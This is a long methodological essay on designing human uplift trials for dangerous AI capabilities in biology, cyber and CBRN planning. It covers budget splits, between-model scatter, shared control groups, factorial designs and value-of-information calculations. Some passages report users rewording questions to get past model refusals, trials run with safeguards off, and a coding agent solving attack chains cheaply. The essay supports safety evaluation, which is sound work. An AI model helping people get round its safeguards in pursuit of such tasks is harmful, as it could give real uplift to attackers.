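Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so practical laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several options, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempts and found that 33 had chosen correctly, of whom 29 had also used a suitable method. The success rate was therefore 41% among people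 with a workable plan, compared with 21% under the original count.

This changes what the null result implies for later models. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%. The actual rate was 16%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the apparent skill barrier could have come from the models' mistakes. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they also performed much better with badly written prompts.

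Researchers can put the same recorded questions to each new model and check its answers without recruiting anyone. The questions could serve as a benchmark of what novices really ask, including when they are vague or confused. The test becomes less realistic once an answer differs from the original, because a real person would then have asked something else. The recordings also can't show whether people would follow better advice or carry it out successfully. 17 participants never requested materials, so a correct answer at this step might not have helped them.

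Rodriguez and colleagues also chose this step partly because they expected AI to be useful there, so gains elsewhere in the task could be smaller. Their findings are a good reason not to apply the 2025 null result to 2026 models, but don't show the most those models could help. Clearing a 2026 model for this kind of work would still require a new trial.

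## More models or more participants?

The funder of a new trial has to divide the budget between models and participants. Most of the calculations so far leave out between-model scatter, so they give little reason to pay for more models than it takes to fit a curve. Once scatter is included, a second model can be worth more than another hundred participants.

A larger trial of one model reduces sampling error but not the error from models' scatter around the curve, because every participant uses the same model. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the estimated height of the curve at the model's score has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people take part. The trial's confidence interval excludes this error because it applies only to the model tested.

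In its summary of the 2025 trial, Active Site says that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample. That is true for the models tested that summer, but testing other models would help more in interpreting the scores of later models.

The opposite mistake is to spread the budget over as many models as possible. With one AI user and one control participant per model, the only possible results of each study are a rise of 100 points, a fall of 100 points or no difference. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but every extra model adds set-up costs, which soon use up the budget.

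### The best number of pairs per model

Education researchers face the same problem when they assign whole schools to a teaching method. Adding a pupil is cheaper than adding a school, but pupils at the same school share its peculiarities. In *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials*, Raudenbush (1997) derives the best number of people per group and notes that it matches an older result for surveys. In anchor studies, a model corresponds to a school, and a *pair* (one person with AI and one without) corresponds to a pupil.

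Let *C* be the cost of including a model before anyone takes part, and *c* the cost of each pair. Let *v* be the sampling variance of one pair's result and *τ²* the variance of the scatter. With *n* pairs per model, a budget *B* covers *k = B/(C + cn)* models. If their scores balance around the threshold, the variance of a fitted straight line there is

**(τ² + v/n) / k = (τ² + v/n)(C + cn) / B**

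Multiplying out the brackets gives *τ²C + vc + τ²cn + vC/n*. The first two terms don't depend on *n*. The third grows with *n* because money spent on participants can't pay for models, and the fourth shrinks because larger studies have less sampling error. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

**n = √[(C / c) × (v / τ²)]**

The best number of pairs per model is therefore the square root of the product of two ratios, the cost per model over the cost per pair and the sampling variance per pair over the scatter variance. This number doesn't depend on the budget, so a funder with more money should test more models instead of running larger studies of each. It is also the best number for estimating the slope, as long as the models are equally spread out.

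The best number of people per group depends heavily on the relative cost of groups and people and on how much of the variance lies between groups. In one of Raudenbush's cases, a new group costs 50 times as much as a new person and differences between groups make up 1% of the total variance, so each group should have 70 people. In another, a group costs only twice as much as a person and differences between groups make up half the variance, so one person per group is enough.

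### A worked budget

Suppose each model costs $200,000 to include and each pair costs $10,000. These prices are invented. The sampling variance of a pair is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI. It is 0.21 for rates of 20% and 5%, and 0.30 for the 27% and 12% that experts forecast for the Active Site trial. We use a slightly more cautious 0.32. A scatter of 5 percentage points has a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025, so

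**n = √[(200,000 / 10,000) × (0.32 / 0.0025)] = √2,560 ≈ 51 pairs**

The table shows what a budget of $2.8 million achieves, allowing fractional numbers of models. The last three columns give the standard error at the threshold, in percentage points, for different amounts of scatter.

| Pairs per model | Models covered | Scatter of 2 points | Scatter of 5 points | Scatter of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
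| 1 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 36 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 51 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 83 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 10.6 |

With a scatter of 5 points, the standard error is 5.1 points for 20 pairs per model, 4.7 for 51 and 4.8 for 83. Halving or doubling the best number of pairs raises the standard error by only about 5%, so planners don't need exact costs or variances. Only extreme allocations do badly. The single large trial has a standard error of 6.1 points, although the standard error calculated from its own data would be 3.5.

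Doubling the scatter to 10 points halves the best number of pairs to about 25. A plan with 83 pairs per model then has a standard error of 7.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the best plan.

The number of models must be whole, and four models with 50 pairs each cost exactly $2.8 million and do as well as 3.9 would. Five models with 36 pairs each are nearly as good if the scatter is 5 points and better if it is 10. The fifth model also helps check the shape of the curve.

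The analysis also has to allow for scatter. If researchers treat the 200 pairs from four models as a single sample, they will get a standard error of 4.0 points at the threshold, when the true figure is 4.7 with a scatter of 5 points and 6.4 with a scatter of 10. Raudenbush quotes the statistician Cornfield, who in 1978 called the equivalent shortcut in group trials "an exercise in self-deception".

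### What trials really cost

The METR essay puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks because models usually beat the experts within months, after which the benchmark can no longer rule out risk. A benchmark used as a proxy score stays useful for longer if stronger models still score higher on it.

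The $1.9 million works out to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. One more participant would probably have cost much less, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. The essay doesn't break down the total, so the invented prices above could be far off.

Righetti adds that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward. This is true if the same participants get access to more models, but such a trial produces one result for all the models combined. To place a new model on the curve, researchers need an *arm* for it, a group of participants who use only that model. These participants cost as much as any others, but the new arm can share the trial's existing task design, ethics approval, laboratory and graders.

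Sharing these costs greatly changes the best number of participants per model. Suppose a further arm costs only $20,000 plus $5,000 per participant. At a success rate of 20%, one AI user's result has a sampling variance of 0.16. With a scatter of 5 points, the formula gives √(4 × 64), or 16 participants per model. At that price, evaluators might run out of suitable models before they ran out of money, in which case they should spend the rest on larger arms.

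### Sharing a control group

A trial with several arms also needs only one group of internet-only controls. Four separate trials with 50 pairs each use 400 people, half of them controls. If 20% succeed in every group, each trial measures uplift with a standard error of 8 points. A joint trial could instead assign about 67 people to each of the four models and leave 133 as controls. This would reduce the standard error of each comparison to 6 points with the same number of people.

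The control group in this design is twice the size of each arm. One more control participant improves all the comparisons with the control group, while one more AI user improves only one. With *k* arms of *n* people and a control group of *n₀*, each comparison has a variance proportional to *1/n + 1/n₀*. For a fixed total number of people, this is smallest when

**n₀ = √k × n**

The exact ratio isn't critical. Five equal groups of 80 would give a standard error of 6.3 points. The rule also assumes that outcomes vary equally in all groups. If only 5% of controls succeed and 20% of AI users do, outcomes vary less among controls, so the control group should be about 0.55√k times the size of each AI arm, or 1.1 times with four AI arms.

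A drawback of sharing controls is that chance error in the control group affects every model's estimate. If chance raises the control group's success rate by 3 points, every model's uplift appears 3 points lower than it is, and the whole curve moves down. If the curve's slope is half a point of uplift per score point, the estimated crossing score is then 6 points too high, and a developer might clear models that are over the threshold.

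The slope doesn't change, since the same error is subtracted from every result. It depends only on how the AI groups differ from one another. (If researchers report uplift as a ratio, however, they divide every result by the same wrong number, which changes the slope as well.)

The square-root rule is designed for comparing each model with the controls, so it isn't necessarily best for fitting a curve. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, putting half of all participants in the control group gives the most precise estimate of the curve's average height. Estimating the slope doesn't require controls. Evaluators who want a crossing score need both estimates, and should favor a larger control group if the slope is already fairly clear.

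Suppose a joint trial costs $200,000 to set up with its first model, plus $20,000 for each additional model and $5,000 for each participant. The budget of $2.8 million pays for eight models and 492 participants. The comparison of plans below assumes that half the models score 40 and half score 80, with a scatter of 5 points and 20% success in every group.

| Plan for $2.8 million | Standard error at 60 | Standard error of slope |
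|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials, 50 pairs each | 4.7 points | 0.24 |
| One trial, eight models, control group set by the √k rule | 4.5 points | 0.14 |
| One trial, eight models, half of participants as controls | 4.0 points | 0.16 |

Most of the gain is in the slope. At the threshold, the √k plan is barely better than separate trials because more than half of its remaining variance comes from the control group.

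Anthropic's April 2026 virology trial had this structure, with ten people using Opus 4.6, twelve using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. The √k rule would have put about 12 of the 28 in the control group and 8 in each model group. That would have cut the standard error of each comparison with the controls by about a tenth, but raised the standard error of the comparison between the two models by about 15%. The small control group probably did little harm, since Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was a fixed number of critical failures rather than a difference from the controls.

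If Active Site had given each developer's models a separate arm and followed the √k rule, it would have split its 153 participants into three arms of about 32 and a control group of 56. On the cell culture task, the standard error of each comparison with the controls would have been about 10.5 points instead of the actual 7.8.

Testing each model in a separate trial with its own control group adds another kind of noise, because differences between the control groups look like variation between the models. Anthropic's reported scores and uplifts imply that the internet-only groups averaged about 0.31 for Sonnet 3.7, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.34 for Opus 4.5. The longer time limit explains some of the increase for Opus 4.5, but chance differences between small groups probably contributed too.

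A joint trial can include only the models available when it starts, and any flaw in its task affects all of them. If evaluators later run a second trial, they can retest one model from the first. A large change in that model's result would suggest that the two trials' results don't belong on the same curve.

### Estimating scatter from a few studies

The formula requires a value for scatter, which nobody has measured for dangerous tasks. Without replicates, evaluators have to estimate scatter from how far the results lie from a fitted curve, after allowing for sampling error.

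Fitting a straight line uses up two results, so three studies leave only one independent deviation from the line, and the data would be consistent with almost any amount of scatter. Six studies leave four, which is still very few. If each study has 50 pairs and the true scatter is 5 points, a standard test has only about a 15% chance of detecting any scatter. A typical 95% interval for the scatter would run from zero to about 26 points.

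Larger studies help only up to a point. With 200 pairs per model, the chance of detecting the scatter rises to about 45%. Even if the six studies had no sampling error, the interval would run from about 3 to 14 points, because six models are a small sample of the models that might have the same score.

A non-significant test therefore doesn't prove that scatter is zero. Raudenbush warns against testing for scatter and then assuming it is zero if the result is non-significant, because this understates uncertainty, and recommends presuming in most practical cases that the test has missed a real difference. NIH, the US medical research agency, similarly advises planners of group trials to use realistic, data-based estimates of how much groups differ.

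Some of those data could come from cheaper tests that need no new participants. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five virology protocols by itself, with extra tools. The protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using the model. If the two figures were also close for other models, evaluators could have many models write protocols and measure the scatter on the same scale. They could also give the recorded questions that Rodriguez and colleagues studied to several models with the same benchmark score, and measure how much the accuracy of the models' advice varies. Both methods would miss scatter that comes from how well people can work with a particular model.

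Existing results suggest there is some scatter. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT, almost the same as Mythos Preview's 0.57, but a panel run by Deloitte judged it more capable overall. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored lower, 0.77 against 0.81. Anthropic attributes the lower score partly to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. However, a panel's judgement can't be converted into percentage points of uplift.

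Evaluators could also estimate the scatter by pooling all the models in one analysis, as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory tasks. With only a few models, the estimate would depend heavily on how much scatter the evaluators considered plausible beforehand, so they should report results for several assumptions.

Underestimating scatter raises the standard error more than overestimating it does. With separate trials at the original prices, a team that expects 2 points of scatter would spend the $2.8 million on two models with 120 pairs each. If the scatter is really 10 points, the team's standard error at the threshold is 8.0 points, about a third higher than the 6.1 it could have had. A team that expects 10 points would test six models with 26 pairs each. If the scatter is really 2 points, that team's standard error is 4.6 points, about a sixth higher than the 3.9 it could have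 had.

The team with two models also couldn't discover its mistake, since a straight line passes exactly through any two results. Testing five models with 36 pairs each is safer. The standard error of that plan is within about 2% of the best possible if the scatter is 5 or 10 points, and about 10% above it if the scatter is only 2 points.

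## Which users, tasks and safeguard settings should be tested?

Five trials with 36 pairs of people each could produce very different curves, depending on who takes part and what they have to do. Evaluators have to decide how skilled the users are, how hard the task is, whether the model's safeguards are on, how much time users get and whether anyone trains them in using AI. Two options for each condition make 32 combinations, so testing every combination on five models would take 160 studies.

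Time is the easiest condition to test. If researchers record progress throughout, one eight-hour session also provides results for every shorter limit. This let METR tell when people with Fable 5 had caught up with the other group's final result. However, people might pace themselves differently if they knew they had only four hours. The other conditions need separate groups or repeated sessions.

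### Varying several conditions at once

A *factorial design* tests every combination of conditions, rather than changing one at a time from a baseline. Three conditions with two settings each make eight groups, which *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a statistics text, shows as the corners of a cube. Each of the cube's 12 edges joins two groups that differ in only one condition, so there are four comparisons for each condition.

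Suppose 160 people use AI and about 20% succeed. If they are split into a baseline group and three groups that each change one condition, with 40 people per group, each effect is a comparison of 40 people with 40 others, and its standard error is 8.9 percentage points. If they are split into eight groups of 20, one for each combination of the three changes, each effect compares 80 people with 80 others, and the standard error falls to 6.3 points. Changing one condition at a time would take twice as many people to reach the same precision.

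A *fractional factorial design* tests only some of the combinations, and a half-fraction tests half of them (Rocke, 2025, *Fractional Factorial Designs*). The table shows a half-fraction for three conditions, with invented results.

| Group | Safeguards | Training in using AI | Users | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | None | Technical | 4 points |
| 2 | Off | None | Novices | 10 points |
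| 3 | On | Two days | Novices | 6 points |
| 4 | Off | Two days | Technical | 18 points |

Each setting appears in two groups, so the team can compare averages. Turning safeguards off raises average uplift from 5 points to 14, and training raises it from 7 to 12. Technical users gain an average of 11 points and novices 8, so technical skill seems to add 3 points.

But suppose skill makes no difference, and training adds 2 points with safeguards on and 8 with them off, perhaps because trained people get more out of a model that answers everything. This is an *interaction*: the effect of one condition depends on another. One technical group has training and no safeguards, and the other has safeguards and no training, so the interaction looks exactly like an effect of skill. The design also can't separate the effect of safeguards from an interaction between skill and training, or the effect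 of training from an interaction between skill and safeguards.

The remedy, described in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, is to run the other half of the design. In this example, technical users in the missing four groups would gain 3 points *less* than novices. Averaging the two halves gives the true effect of skill, which is zero, and reveals the interaction.

A half-fraction reduces the number of AI groups from eight to four, but it needs as many participants for the same precision. With 160 AI users, each effect compares 80 people with 80, whether they are split into four groups of 40 or eight groups of 20. A half-fraction is therefore worthwhile if each group needs its own preparation, such as a separate version of the task. Otherwise, evaluators might as well run all eight. Either design needs only two control groups, one of novices and one of technical users,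 because safeguards and AI training don't affect people who have no AI.

### Tasks where a difference can show

Task difficulty mattered a great deal in the cyber trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three *attack chains*, each a series of challenges that make up a complete operation. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The uplift of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants came from the easiest chain, and almost nobody completed the harder two.

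Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect a levelling of skills, which other studies have found. But the trial was too small to establish this. If participants were divided evenly by skill and access, and about a quarter of each group finished, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a standard error of about 14 points. Measuring the difference in uplift between two halves of a trial takes four times as many people as measuring the overall uplift with the same precision.

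The harder chains were uninformative because of the floor effect, and a task that nearly everyone completes would be just as uninformative. Evaluators should therefore look for tasks that a modest share of the control group completes. Similarly, in a hacking contest with 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight, AI's advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The contest did not assign teams at random, however, so the AI teams may have differed from the human teams in other ways.

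Within the chains, novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people enough skill or motivation to get started. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. Speed among finishers is hard to interpret because, if AI helps slower people finish, their times raise the AI group's average and hide some of the benefit.

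A task can stop being a useful test in well under a year. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The harder chains had gone from nearly impossible to nearly trivial in well under a year, so a trial that used only those chains could have missed the rise in capability in between. A series of tasks of gradually increasing difficulty would be more likely to detect it.

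The retest also changed two conditions at once, using newer models and running them as agents instead of chatbots. Rocke gives the example of a chemical experiment in which every hotter run also has less catalyst, so no analysis can separate the effects of temperature and catalyst. Evaluators could separate the effects of model and setup by also testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. They would need to reset the target system before each test, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on changes a different model had already made.

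### Safeguards on or off

Half of the AI users in the RAND trial encountered refusals, and 40% of those users needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured the models' abilities and their safeguards together. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two large novice trials in biology, reports that nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study said they had no difficulty getting information despite the safety filters. These findings can both be true, because people may not count a refusal as a difficulty if they get an answer by rewording the question. But they make it hard to know how much one trial's results would change under the other's safeguards.

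Safeguards can also change during a study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. One practitioner, who was working on a cybersecurity study, had noticed the same model refusing many more requests than it did when planning began. The practitioner no longer had access to the earlier version.

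Anchor studies are better run with safeguards off, because safeguards vary between companies and from month to month, which would add to the scatter in the results. Anthropic turned them off in its 2025 trial of weapons planning, according to the Future of Life Institute. Results from such studies describe the danger if safeguards fail or someone steals the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it was not estimating what the public could do with the protected version.

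Evaluators who need that estimate can give one group the protected model and another the unprotected one, and compare both with the same control group. But ordinary participants may give up after a few refusals, so the comparison should also include people who are good at getting around safeguards.

### Making a plan and improving one

In a *crossover design*, each person works both with and without AI. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many people as a trial with two separate groups, although each person works twice. The usual version uses two matched tasks and has half the participants start with AI, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Those who start with AI may still learn things from it that help them in the second session.

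Amazon used a partial crossover in a study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The study divided 527 participants with limited scientific training among the four domains and three groups, with 35 to 49 people per group in each domain. One group wrote a plan with only the internet and revised it the next day with an unreleased model. Another group had the model from the start. A control group wrote a plan with the internet and did not return. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

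This gives two measures of uplift. For *generative uplift*, Gupta and colleagues compare plans written with the model from the start with all the plans written without it. The crossover group's first plans count as controls too, which doubles the control group and cuts the standard error by about 13% without recruiting more people. For *revisionist uplift*, they compare the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

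A serious weakness of the revisionist measure is that the crossover group had an extra four-hour session as well as the model, and people can often improve a plan just by returning to it the next day. Gupta and colleagues could have subtracted that improvement if the control group had also returned to revise its plans with the internet alone.

Uplift counted as *material* only if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, for both making and improving plans. Only the radiological domain qualified. In at least one domain, the effects on making and improving plans were significant in opposite directions, so a study of only one task could have been badly misleading. But requiring gains on both makes it easier to miss a real danger. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would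 detect real effects only 64% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish these confirmed findings from preliminary screening signals. One such signal was whether experts rated at least 10% of the model-assisted work as equal to expert instruction. All four domains passed that mark, with rates from 19% to 69%. This measure has no control group, so it shows how good the assisted work was but not how much the model added. It would be sensible to screen many conditions cheaply this way and reserve controlled trials for those that show a signal. At the screening stage, a gain in either making or improving plans should be enough to justify a trial, because the trial can rule out false alarms.

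The highest of many noisy results is probably too high, so confirming it requires new data. Amazon added safeguards where the results were worrying, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. Some of that drop could be chance, because domains chosen for their high results would tend to score lower the next time even without new safeguards. Retesting the original model alongside the revised one would show how much the safeguards contributed.

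The choice of control group can change what a result means. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used a model called Beam to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and ten others used another model, Kimi K3. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get. The report also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a comparison between two AI groups can't establish that by itself, because both groups could have done far better than people with only the internet. Anchor trials should therefore always include an internet-only group.

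### Today's users and future ones

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they could use it after a few years of practice. A trial usually measures the first, but a developer about to release a model may need to know the second. Another interviewee said that a complete beginner with AI might gain little today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning.

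This matters when evaluators want to keep using a curve. In the straight-line version of the invented example, suppose users' better habits add 5 percentage points of uplift at every benchmark score. The crossing score then falls from 60 to 50. Evaluators relying on an old anchor would clear models scoring between 50 and 60, which had become dangerous only because users' habits had improved.

The interviewees suggest measuring people's experience with AI, balancing it across groups and offering training. Researchers could also assign training at random and use the trained group to estimate how people will use AI in the future. But a few days of training can't reproduce years of practice or account for better future software. In the Claude Code retest, for example, the agent needed almost none of the skill that participants had lacked. Evaluators can also run the model alone on the same task.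 If it does much better than the people using it, users probably have a lot of room to improve.

### Novices or experts?

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education and people with completed degrees in the field. They argue that complete beginners couldn't act on a model's advice, and that experts can already plan such attacks. They also say that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but that worry seems misplaced in a randomised trial, because the control group would contain experts too. Their better argument is that safety frameworks mostly focus on whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lacked them.

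One reason to test experts is that they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, so they may benefit from a model long before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will learn of the risk late. Some past attackers were also highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

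But novices are far more numerous. Suppose a country has 100 million novices and 100,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 experts would then make an attempt. A model that raises the experts' chance of success by 30 percentage points adds 0.03 expected successes. Raising the novices' chance by only 0.03 percentage points would add just as many, and no realistic trial could detect an effect that small. So a null result among novices doesn't show that experts are the greater danger, although the calculation would change substantially if experts were more likely to attempt an attack or if organised groups recruited them.

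The evidence doesn't show that either novices or experts always gain more from AI. Novices gained more on RAND's easiest attack chain. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of threat planning, experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since experts can often do easy tasks without AI and novices may fail hard ones even with it. Each group therefore needs tasks suited to its level, because comparing them on a single task mostly measures which group the task suits.

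The decision threshold should determine which group the high-fidelity study tests. Anthropic's lower threshold is about people with a basic technical background, so novices with some science training are the right participants. Its higher threshold is about well-resourced teams, as MCNAIR notes, and a trial with individual students would provide little evidence about them. Because experts are scarce and differ widely in skill, a crossover trial is especially useful for studying them.

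### The worst condition or typical ones?

A developer could test only the worst plausible condition, such as trained users with no safeguards. A convincing null result there should also apply to milder conditions, just as one for the strongest model should apply to weaker models.

It is hard to know which condition is worst. In the RAND trial, novices seem to have gained more than technical users, though evaluators might reasonably have picked technical users to test. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. Running a small factorial screen, then a larger trial of the condition with the highest result, is safer than guessing.

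A bad result in the worst condition is also weak evidence about ordinary use. In the half-fraction example, uplift is 18 points for trained people without safeguards but only 4 for untrained people with them. If 5% of would-be attackers were in the worst condition and the rest in the mildest, the average would be 4.7 points, well below the threshold of 15. A regulator deciding whether safeguards are good enough for a release needs both figures. The share in the worst condition wouldn't stay at 5%, though, because determined attackers can train themselves and look for ways around safeguards. For severe harms, most of the money should therefore go to testing the worst condition.

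Keeping the conditions the same across models is even more important for a curve. Evaluators could run every anchor trial with safeguards off, trained users and the same set of tasks, then vary the conditions in one factorial study of a single model. If typical users gain 8 points less than trained ones in that study, evaluators could lower the whole curve by 8 points to estimate typical use. That adjustment assumes the difference is the same at every score, which can't be true where nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds. Repeating a few of the study's groups with a second model that has a different score would show how far evaluators can trust the adjustment.

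## How much is another study worth, and where is it worth most?

A study can measure uplift precisely and still be a poor use of money if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after a study instead of before it. It is zero when one action is best under every possible result. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) gives a short proof: that action's expected cost before a test equals the average of its expected costs after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result, so testing does not lower the expected cost.

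Doctors have long considered a test useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces this approach to a 1975 model by Pauker and Kassirer. For AI, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends specifying which decision depends on an evaluation before designing it. If a developer has already committed to putting its strictest safeguards on a new model, an uplift trial of any size has no value for that decision.

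### A release decision

Suppose a developer must either release a model or restrict it. Missing a dangerous model costs nine times as much as needlessly restricting a safe one. This ratio is invented, and the cost of a needless restriction serves as the unit. If *p* is the chance that the model is over the decision threshold, then

**expected cost of releasing = 9p**

**expected cost of restricting = 1 − p**

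The two are equal when *p* is 10%. The developer should release the model below this break-even chance and restrict it above. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the same rule in odds. With a cost ratio of 9, the developer should release only if the odds of danger are 1 to 9 or lower.

A study that showed with certainty whether the model was over the threshold would give the developer *perfect information*. The developer would then avoid both mistakes, so the study would be worth the developer's current expected loss, which is the smaller of *9p* and *1 − p*. That is 0.09 at a 1% chance of danger, 0.9 at 10% and 0.5 at 50%.

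A study is worth less at 50% than at 10%, even though the developer is least certain at 50% whether the model is safe. At 50% the developer will restrict the model without a study, so a study helps only if the model turns out to be safe, and it then avoids a loss of one unit. At 10% the developer has no reason to prefer either action, because each has an expected loss of 0.9.

No real study is perfect, so these figures are an upper limit on what one can be worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) turns this limit into a stopping rule, under which evidence gathering ends once even perfect information would be worth less than it costs.

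### Which model to test

Suppose evaluators' estimate of the crossing score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8. If there is no scatter, a model is dangerous when its score is at or above the crossing score, so a model that scores 60 has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The chance falls to 10% at a score of about 50, which is 1.28 standard deviations below 60, so a model with that score is the most valuable to test.

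If restricting a safe model were as bad as leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, the best score at which to run another study would be 60. Because leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is worse, the developer restricts models even when the probability that they are dangerous is well below 50%. The hard decisions are about models near that cutoff, so the best score is below 60. The criteria that compare designs only by their precision don't account for how bad each mistake is.

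People with different stakes in a wrong decision will therefore want different studies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that stakeholders differ in how much they tolerate needless scrutiny of safe systems or too little scrutiny of dangerous ones. A developer that weighed the two mistakes equally would test a model scoring 60, while a regulator that considered too little scrutiny 99 times as bad as needless scrutiny would test one scoring about 41.

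The score of 50 also depends on the assumption that the study informs a decision about only the tested model, whereas an anchor study should inform decisions about other models too. If one decision is pending at every whole score, and a perfect study of one model shows only whether the crossing score is above or below that model's score, the best model to test scores about 57. That study would save 6.3 units across all the decisions, compared with 4.4 for a study at 50 and 6.0 for one at 60. A study near the middle of the plausible range rules out more possibilities, which partly offsets the effect of unequal costs.

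Scatter has the opposite effect. On the straight line from the invented example, uplift rises by half a percentage point per score point, so a standard deviation of 8 in the crossing score means a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in a model's uplift. Scatter of 5 percentage points raises this to 6.4. A model then has a 10% chance of being dangerous at a score of about 44, so a developer deciding about a single model should start testing earlier.

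### What an imprecise study is worth

A study that is often wrong can change a decision only when the developer is already fairly close to the break-even chance. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the limits for a medical test. Let *Se* be the chance that a study flags a dangerous model and *Sp* the chance that it clears a safe one. With a cost ratio of 9, the study is worth running only if the chance of danger lies between

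**(1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + 9Se]** and **Sp / [Sp + 9(1 − Se)]**

If both accuracies are 80%, the limits are 2.7% and 31%, which correspond to scores of about 45 and 56. A study of a model scoring 60 is then worthless, because even a favourable result would only lower the chance of danger from 50% to 20%, which is still too high for a release.

Uplift trials give a measured rise rather than a pass or fail. The table assumes the same straight line, with a known slope and no scatter. A standard error of 8 points requires about 32 people per group, and reducing it to 4 points requires about 128.

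| Score of the model tested | Chance it is dangerous | Value of perfect information | Value with a standard error of 4 points | Value with a standard error of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 3% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 55 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best score stays at about 50, but the choice of model matters much more when the trial is small. Perfect information is worth a little less than twice as much at 50 as at 60. For the trial with 128 people per group, the ratio is about ten to one. The smaller trial is useful only within a few points of 50. (Several studies that look worthless one at a time can still be useful together.)

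To decide whether a trial is worth its price, evaluators have to put its value and cost in the same units. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, subtract the cost of a study from its expected value and choose the sample size with the largest difference. Suppose a needless restriction blocks some biology questions for a few months and costs $20 million. At the earlier prices of $200,000 per model and $10,000 per pair of participants, the smaller trial costs $520,000 and the larger one $1.48 million. For a model scoring 50, the smaller trial is worth about $6 million and the larger about $10 million, so the larger trial is worth more even after subtracting its cost. For a model scoring 60, the larger trial is worth only about $1 million, which is less than it costs.

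### Forecasts as a starting point

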